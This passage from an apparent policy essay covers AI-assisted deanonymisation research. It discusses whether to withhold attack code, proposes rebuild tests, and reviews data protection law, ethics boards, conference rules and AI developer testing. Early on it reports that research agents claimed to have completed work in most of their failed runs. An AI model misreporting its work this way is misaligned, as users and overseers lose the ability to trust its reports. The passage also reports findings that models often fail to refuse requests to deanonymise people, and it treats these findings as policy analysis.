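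Stronger agents still struggle outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 93 papers from fields such as chemistry, optics and robotics. The best, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 papers (14%) and averaged 59% for partial progress.

An attacker may be content with partial success. If the original system can unmask 45 people in 100 and a poor copy can unmask 20, the copy is still dangerous. Counting only the copies that fully match the original therefore understates the risk. A poor copy may also name the wrong people more often.

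An unskilled attacker may not notice that their copy of the attack works poorly. In *RECLAIM*, the most common mistake was writing out a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, describes a study in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75%) still ended with a message that the work was complete. A programmer would test the system before trusting it, but someone who relied entirely on the agent might trust a wrong result and accuse the wrong person.

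### Why the protection wears off

Researchers can't withdraw a paper once people have copied it. If agents in 2026 can't reconstruct the attack from the paper's description, agents in 2027 can still try, so a team has to consider how its paper might help future agents as well as present ones.

AI agents have quickly become better at replicating papers, although the tests are hard to compare. On PaperBench, a test in which agents must replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent scored 21% in early 2025. On a subset of the papers, it scored 27%, compared with 41% for human researchers. By August 2026, *ReproAgent* (2026) reported a score of 74% on a version that covers only code-writing, where several earlier systems had scored between 45% and 63%. Writing plausible code is easier than getting it to produce the right result, so the 74% doesn't mean that agents have overtaken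 the human researchers.

Better models can also make the withheld procedure unnecessary. The stages of a multi-stage system may mainly compensate for the weaknesses of its underlying model. If a later model can do the same job when asked directly, withholding the procedure no longer gives protection, even if nobody has reconstructed it. Lermen and colleagues expect that, without countermeasures, future models will enable almost any attacker to carry out their attack.

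Papers that withhold their code sometimes still reveal parts of the method in their text. Lermen and colleagues kept their matching code private, but their appendices contain some of its prompts and detailed rules for preparing the data. An agent working from the whole paper would have much more information about the method than one working from a news report.

Model safeguards may slow some attempts to rebuild a withheld procedure. Muthupandiyan and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because it refused the task. But Kimi K3, which anyone can download, averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN when given the full paper. Refusals therefore hold back only attackers who can't or won't switch to another model.

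Someone who copied Lermen and colleagues' code for use on a different site might have to repeat much of the tuning. A component that had improved results in one of their Reddit tests more than halved recall in another, from 8.7% to 3.6% at 90% precision. The advantage of having the code rather than only the paper may therefore be smaller than it seems.

### What withholding costs

Without the attack procedure, defenders lose a way to test their protections. A charity that wants to check its redaction of interviews before publishing them has to build its own attack system. If that system identifies nobody, the charity can't easily tell whether the redaction is good or the system is bad. It might then publish interviews that a better system could trace to the people interviewed.

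Withholding also makes mistakes and inflated claims harder to expose. In a challenge described in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026), 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from a machine-learning conference and fully reproduced 266 of them. At least one claim was found to be false or disputed in 23% of the papers, though reviewers later overturned some of these verdicts. Many other checks were inconclusive, and missing materials were a main reason. Hugging Face's guide to the challenge, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, cites the lack of code in many AI papers as a reason for holding it.

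One of the confirmed mistakes was a mismatch between the formula in a paper and the formula in its code. Nobody can find such a mistake by reading the paper alone. A deanonymisation paper could have a similar fault. If its program removed fewer identifying details from the profiles than the paper stated, the published recall would be too high.

Rebuilding the system doesn't fully solve this problem. In *RECLAIM*, agents ran a faithful version of the method 76 times without getting close enough to the published result. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of these misses came from the agents' mistakes rather than ordinary variation between runs. If an outsider's copy of a deanonymisation system identified 30% of people and the paper reported 45%, the original researchers could reply that the copy was poor.

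Secrecy also favours people with the right contacts. A researcher who knows the team may get the code after a phone call, while someone at a small university or a privacy group abroad may never get a reply. The forum and dossier studies shared three researchers, who could draw on experience that other groups lacked. Access can bring large benefits, as Mosk found for the firms given early use of Claude Mythos Preview.

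### What a few months can buy

A short delay can still be worth having. If a forum needs four months to restrict bulk downloads, attackers who rebuild a withheld system in a week have nearly four months to copy the forum. If the rebuild takes six months, they finish after the restrictions are in place and can use only what somebody has already copied.

The delay protects users much less if the forum does nothing. An attacker with a list of 1,000 accounts to unmask will start six months later, perhaps with a better model. Some targets may delete their posts in the meantime, but most will not know they should.

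Lermen and colleagues argue for publishing a warning while the attack is still difficult to carry out, so that others can respond in time. Their own result shows that this time can be wasted. Li kept the prompts secret, which gave Anthropic at least a month to act, but the company left the interviews online after Li's warning, and the second team could still attack them.

In computer security, researchers often withhold details only until a particular event. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, promises more technical details once defences are available or an agreed date has passed. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) withholds its most effective attack settings until the developers of the affected systems have had an agreed period to respond.

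Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues set an end date for withholding. Old posts can't be repaired, so a deanonymisation team can't promise to release its code after a fix. But it could agree with platforms on what they will do in the first few months, and commit to reconsidering when attackers can cheaply rebuild the system. Files about real people should stay private even if the code is released.

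### Measuring how hard a rebuild is

Researchers could replace much of this guesswork with a rebuild test, which measures the time and money needed to recreate an attack from the published text alone. They would learn more from this than from asking one outsider to reconstruct the method before publication, because the test would compare many attempts made with different amounts of information.

An independent laboratory could recruit programmers with no experience of deanonymisation and give each an AI coding agent. They would work on isolated computers and try to rebuild the system, using it to match accounts belonging to invented people. A rebuild would count as successful if it reached at least 80% of the original system's recall at the same precision, on a test set the programmers had not seen. Afterwards the laboratory would delete the rebuilt systems and publish only the success rates,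 times and costs.

One group should receive only the news that such an attack is possible. Without this comparison, the laboratory couldn't tell how much the paper had helped, because some programmers would have succeeded anyway. With 20 people in each group and a limit of two weeks, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Material provided | Successful rebuilds | Typical time | Typical cost |
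|---|---|---|---|
| **News that the attack is possible** | 4 of 20 | 9 days | $900 |
| **Non-operational summary** | 5 of 20 | 9 days | $850 |
| **Full paper without code** | 13 of 20 | 4 days | $400 |
| **Full paper with code** | 19 of 20 | 1 day | $60 |

In this example, the summary adds little or nothing to the news alone, since a difference of one success could easily be chance. The full paper more than triples the number of successful rebuilds, and withholding the code then delays a successful programmer by only about three days. Keeping the code private while publishing the rest would therefore protect few people, so the team should shorten its account of the method.

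The best time for the test is before publication, when no model can have learned the method from the paper. In a later test, the agents could remember part of the answer, as they may have done with ProteinMPNN in *ReproBAIT*. The laboratory should also let AI agents make several attempts without human help, because a real attacker can try again and keep the best result.

A test with no successes would not prove that the system is safe. If all 20 people in a group failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Tests on invented people can't cover attacks that search the live web. To test those attacks, the laboratory would need volunteers and much stricter controls.

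The result would apply only to the models available at the time, so the laboratory should repeat the test after each major release. If programmers with no special experience could rebuild the system in a day for $50, withholding the code would hinder outside checks more than attacks, and the team should consider releasing it. If nearly all of them failed after two weeks, the team would have good reason to keep the code private until the next test.

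## Laws and research rules

Data protection law applies to a team that tests deanonymisation on real people as soon as it downloads their personal data, before it decides what to publish. An ethics board usually reviews the plan, and a conference may later review the paper. AI developers work under separate rules, which mostly concern other dangers.

### Public posts are still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it has no general exception for information that is already public. It can apply to teams outside Europe that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, although it is unclear whether a single test counts as monitoring.

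The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted two relevant sets of draft guidelines in 2026. Under *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a person is identifiable if someone else, by means they are reasonably likely to use, could distinguish that person from others and treat them differently. A long forum history under a made-up name can therefore be personal data even if nobody has found the author's real name.

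Whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The hospital knows who the patients are, but the institute may have no way to find out, in which case the extracts are personal data only for the hospital. A deanonymisation team can hardly claim that it has no way to identify people, because it has built a system to do so. If the team hires an AI company to process the texts on its behalf, the texts are personal data for the company too.

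Whether a published dataset contains personal data depends partly on who is likely to read it. The EDPB cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice considered this question for a press release. Because the release was meant for journalists, the assessment had to allow for the skills of investigative reporters. By the same reasoning, an organisation that puts interviews online today should allow for readers with AI agents. Li's attempts were so cheap that it would be hard to argue that nobody is likely to try to identify the interviewees.

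Accuracy also matters under the guidelines, because an identification technique counts only if its answers are reliable enough to single someone out. A system that is right nine times in ten is much stronger evidence that a dataset is personal data than one that is right one time in twenty.

Data holders therefore have a legal reason to commission re-identification tests. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* proposes a sequence for organisations that want to release AI models trained on personal data. They would start with a low-effort screening to decide how much testing the release needs. If it needs an attack test, they would fix the attacks, measures and pass mark in advance, then write up the results. They would reassess the release if circumstances changed. An organisation could adapt this sequence to interviews or forum posts without much difficulty.

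But the EDPB does not expect organisations to reassess data they judged anonymous under its predecessor's 2014 guidance, although it calls periodic reassessment good practice. A collection of interviews that was judged anonymous in 2019, before language models could search the web for the speakers, may stay online without another check.

These rules could still change. Both sets of guidelines are consultation drafts, and the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would amend the GDPR's definition of personal data. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that the amendments' effect on the guidelines is uncertain.

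### The conditions on research

The GDPR gives scientists some freedom that other users of personal data lack, under conditions explained in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). A European university team that wants to download 5,000 forum histories for a matching test, for example, must be able to show that its work is genuinely scientific. It may then presume that research is compatible with the purpose for which the forum collected the posts, but it still needs a legal basis. Asking 5,000 pseudonymous users for consent would be impractical, so the team would probably rely on the university's public task or on a legitimate interest in research.

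The team must also protect the people in the data. It may use directly identifying information only where strictly necessary, which in a deanonymisation test is mostly for scoring. A European team would have to keep the names separate from the texts, as Desai and colleagues did. Other possible safeguards include ethical oversight, secure computers and protective measures when publishing the results.

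The team must tell users about the study unless doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. It can refuse a user's request to delete their data only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one history out of 5,000 would do neither, so the team would normally have to comply.

The GDPR gives stricter protection to information about some subjects, including health, religion and political opinions. Researchers may sometimes use such information if the person has "manifestly made public" the facts, for example on social media. It is doubtful whether this covers deanonymisation. If the night-shift worker with the beehives describes her depression on the gardening forum, she makes public that somebody with beehives is depressed, but not that she is that person, which is what the test tries to establish.

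### The UK offence

Britain has its own version of the GDPR and also treats one kind of deanonymisation as a crime. Section 171 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it. A controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Using illegally re-identified data is a further offence. The penalty for either is a fine.

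This offence fits a redacted dataset much better than a pseudonymous account. A woman who chooses a made-up username has hidden her own identity, so arguably no controller has de-identified her posts. A stalker who identifies her might not commit the offence, though he could still break harassment or data protection law. A prosecutor could reply that the forum de-identified her by showing her username and hiding her email address.

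The Act also defines re-identification by its result, so naming the wrong person seems to fall outside the offence, however much harm it does.

The main test designs would probably fare as follows, although a court might read the Act differently:

| Test | Who hid the identities | Likely position under section 171 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public profiles with links removed** | The researchers | Lawful, because they did the de-identifying |
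| **One history split in two** | The user or the forum | Probably lawful, because the test links an account only to itself |
| **Volunteers' anonymous texts** | The volunteers | Lawful, because consent is a defence |
| **Closed archive** | The archive's organiser | Lawful if the organiser agrees |
| **Redacted interviews released by a company** | The company | An offence unless the company agrees or a defence applies |

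The Act provides several defences, which the accused has to prove. Some cover crime prevention, legal authority and a reasonable belief that the person concerned would have consented. Another protects people who intend to publish academic work or journalism and reasonably believe that the re-identification is in the public interest.

Section 172 of the Act (*Part 6 Enforcement*, 2018) also gives researchers a defence specifically for testing. They must have acted to test how well the de-identification works, without intending to cause or threaten damage or distress, and must have reasonably believed that the test was in the public interest. They must also notify the controller or the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification.

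Li works in the United States, where this law does not apply. Li emailed Anthropic the day after the interviews came out, which would have met the deadline. A British team that made similar matches but told nobody until its paper appeared would need a different defence, probably the one for academic publication.

Deanonymisation rarely has a clear moment of discovery from which to count 72 hours. A system may suggest a name on Monday, and the researchers may need three weeks to become confident in it. The safest course is to notify someone at the first convincing match and send corrections later. The defence requires nothing else of researchers after the match. They need not wait for a reply before publishing, and the controller need not take the data down.

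The defence does not exempt anyone from the ordinary duties of data protection law. Britain's regulator, the ICO, states in *Text description for Figure 1* that information about anyone who is directly or indirectly identifiable is personal data and is covered by the law.

### What ethics boards review

Most universities require an ethics board to review research on people. The board looks at the risks to participants, how they will give consent and how the researchers will store the data. ETH Zurich's board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues, and the University of Maryland's board reviewed the study by Desai and colleagues. Boards can also change how a study treats people. Cohen's board, for example, told him not to contact the students.

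Approval is weaker evidence that people outside the study are protected. In the United States, the federal regulations for these boards, known as the Common Rule, cover living people whom researchers interact with or obtain identifiable private information about. Public forum posts often don't count as private information, so a board may decide that a test on thousands of Reddit users needs little or no review. In a dossier study, the Common Rule may likewise not protect a volunteer's former partner if the agent finds everything about that person on public websites.

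The Common Rule also instructs boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board can therefore ask what would happen to peer reviewers if an archive leaked, but it has no clear mandate to ask whether a reader might later use the published code to unmask somebody. There is good reason for this limit, since without it a board could block a study because its members disliked the policies it might support. But in deanonymisation research, the limit leaves out of the board's review harm to the people most likely to suffer from a bad publication decision.

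Another weakness is that boards normally approve a study before it starts, when nobody knows whether the system will identify 2% of its targets or 67%. A team could return to the board with its results and a list of what it plans to release. This second review would probably also need a security specialist, because few board members can judge how much a set of prompts would help an attacker.

### What a security conference asks for

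Some conferences have set their own rules to help fill this gap. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, requires authors to discuss ethics and open science in separate parts of their papers. In the ethics part, authors identify everyone the research could affect, describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. Under the open-science policy, authors should share their artefacts by default and explain why they withhold any. They can cite the risk of harm, and the reviewers decide whether that reason is good enough.

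Lermen and colleagues follow this form closely. Their ethics section begins with the people their work could affect: ordinary users, activists, abuse survivors, whistleblowers and the people whose posts they used. They then list harms, including stalking, corporate manipulation and government surveillance, and weigh them against the benefits of warning people. They also describe how they protected the people in their tests, and explain in a separate open-science section why they withheld code and data.

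The statement is careful, but reviewers could have questioned the team on three points. The list of harms leaves out people whom the system wrongly names. The ethics section describes the work as documenting existing risks without introducing new ways to attack, but the paper's introduction presents a four-stage system, designed by the team, that far outperforms earlier methods. The open-science section explains why the artefacts should not be public but does not discuss whether reviewers or approved researchers could see them privately.

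The website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists a version of the paper by Lermen and colleagues. ICLR encourages authors to include statements on ethics and reproducibility but does not require them. How thoroughly a team has to justify its choices therefore depends partly on where it submits.

A conference also has little control over when papers are released, because researchers in this field usually post them online first. Desai and colleagues released theirs as a preprint on December 1, 2026, together with the prompt and code. A committee that later objected could reject the paper, but people would already have copies of the code.

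### Rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

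The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a full report on the risks of each of their most capable models and must keep the supporting records for at least ten years. Where it helps to assess or reduce those risks, they also publish a summary, from which they may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Unlike California's approach, which gives the public a reason for each redaction, the code ensures that a regulator sees the full text.

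Neither SB 53 nor the EU code clearly requires a deanonymisation test. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Using a model to unmask 10,000 forum users would probably not meet that definition, even if several of them were later attacked. The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Mass deanonymisation could qualify, but each developer makes the initial judgement.

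### What developers test

The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. None of them set a threshold for deanonymisation. Developers have occasionally tested something similar. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4V, a model that could analyse images, almost always refused to identify people in photographs. That test measured refusals and did not cover text.

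*Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (Andy Hall, 2026) describes a more recent test, run outside the companies, of whether AI models would help someone harm a specific person. Yaosheng Xu wrote 18 requests covering six kinds of harm and put them to 20 models. In nearly 3,000 trials, the models refused 84% of the time. They almost always refused direct requests for most kinds of harm, but refused direct requests to deanonymise someone only about half the time.

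If Xu divided the 18 requests evenly, only three concerned deanonymisation, so different wording could change the exact rate a lot. But the contrast with the other harms is too large to dismiss.

Xu's study extends the Dictatorship Eval, an earlier test of whether models would help with authoritarian projects such as mass surveillance. According to Hall, Anthropic now uses the earlier test in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This does not mean that Anthropic also runs Xu's extension, which became public only on December 3, 2026. No major developer is publicly known to have committed to measuring how well each new model can deanonymise people.

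Paleka and colleagues call on developers to run such tests before release, when they can still change or delay a model. Outsiders usually can't start testing until attackers also have access. Fable 5.2 was much better than the slightly older Opus 5.5 at recognising Reddit users, and a yearly test by outsiders would detect a change of this size only long after users were exposed to it.

A developer's own test would have weaknesses too. The company has an interest in a reassuring result and could choose people who are hard to identify. It would also test the model alone, while an attacker might combine the model with search tools and other software. An independent organisation with a closed archive could reduce the conflict of interest by running the test itself on an unreleased model. The developer could then publish the score and explain any redactions, as California already requires for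 catastrophic risks.

### Who can overrule the authors

No institution has general authority over what academic teams publish. A privacy regulator can order a team to stop using personal data or delete it, but a working attack program need not contain any personal data. An ethics board can refuse a study but may have no mandate to consider how other people will use its results. A conference can reject a paper, but the team may already have posted it elsewhere. A university could discipline staff for publishing dangerous code, though few have rules that cover this.

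No one can easily overrule a team that withholds too much. A rival researcher who suspects a mistake can ask for the files, but the team can refuse. Conference reviewers can insist on better reasons for withholding, but only until they accept the paper. A company that redacts a report under SB 53 must keep the original for five years, whereas a doctoral student who withholds the logs of a deanonymisation test may have the only copy on a laptop and take it to their next job.

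Data protection law makes it harder to keep such records, because researchers should not hold identifying information longer than they need it. However, the EDPB allows them to store personal data for longer, with safeguards, if the research requires it. A university could use that flexibility to keep the code, settings and scored guesses, with the names removed, for five years on a computer that the authors cannot alter. It could store the list of names elsewhere and delete it as soon as an auditor has checked a sample.
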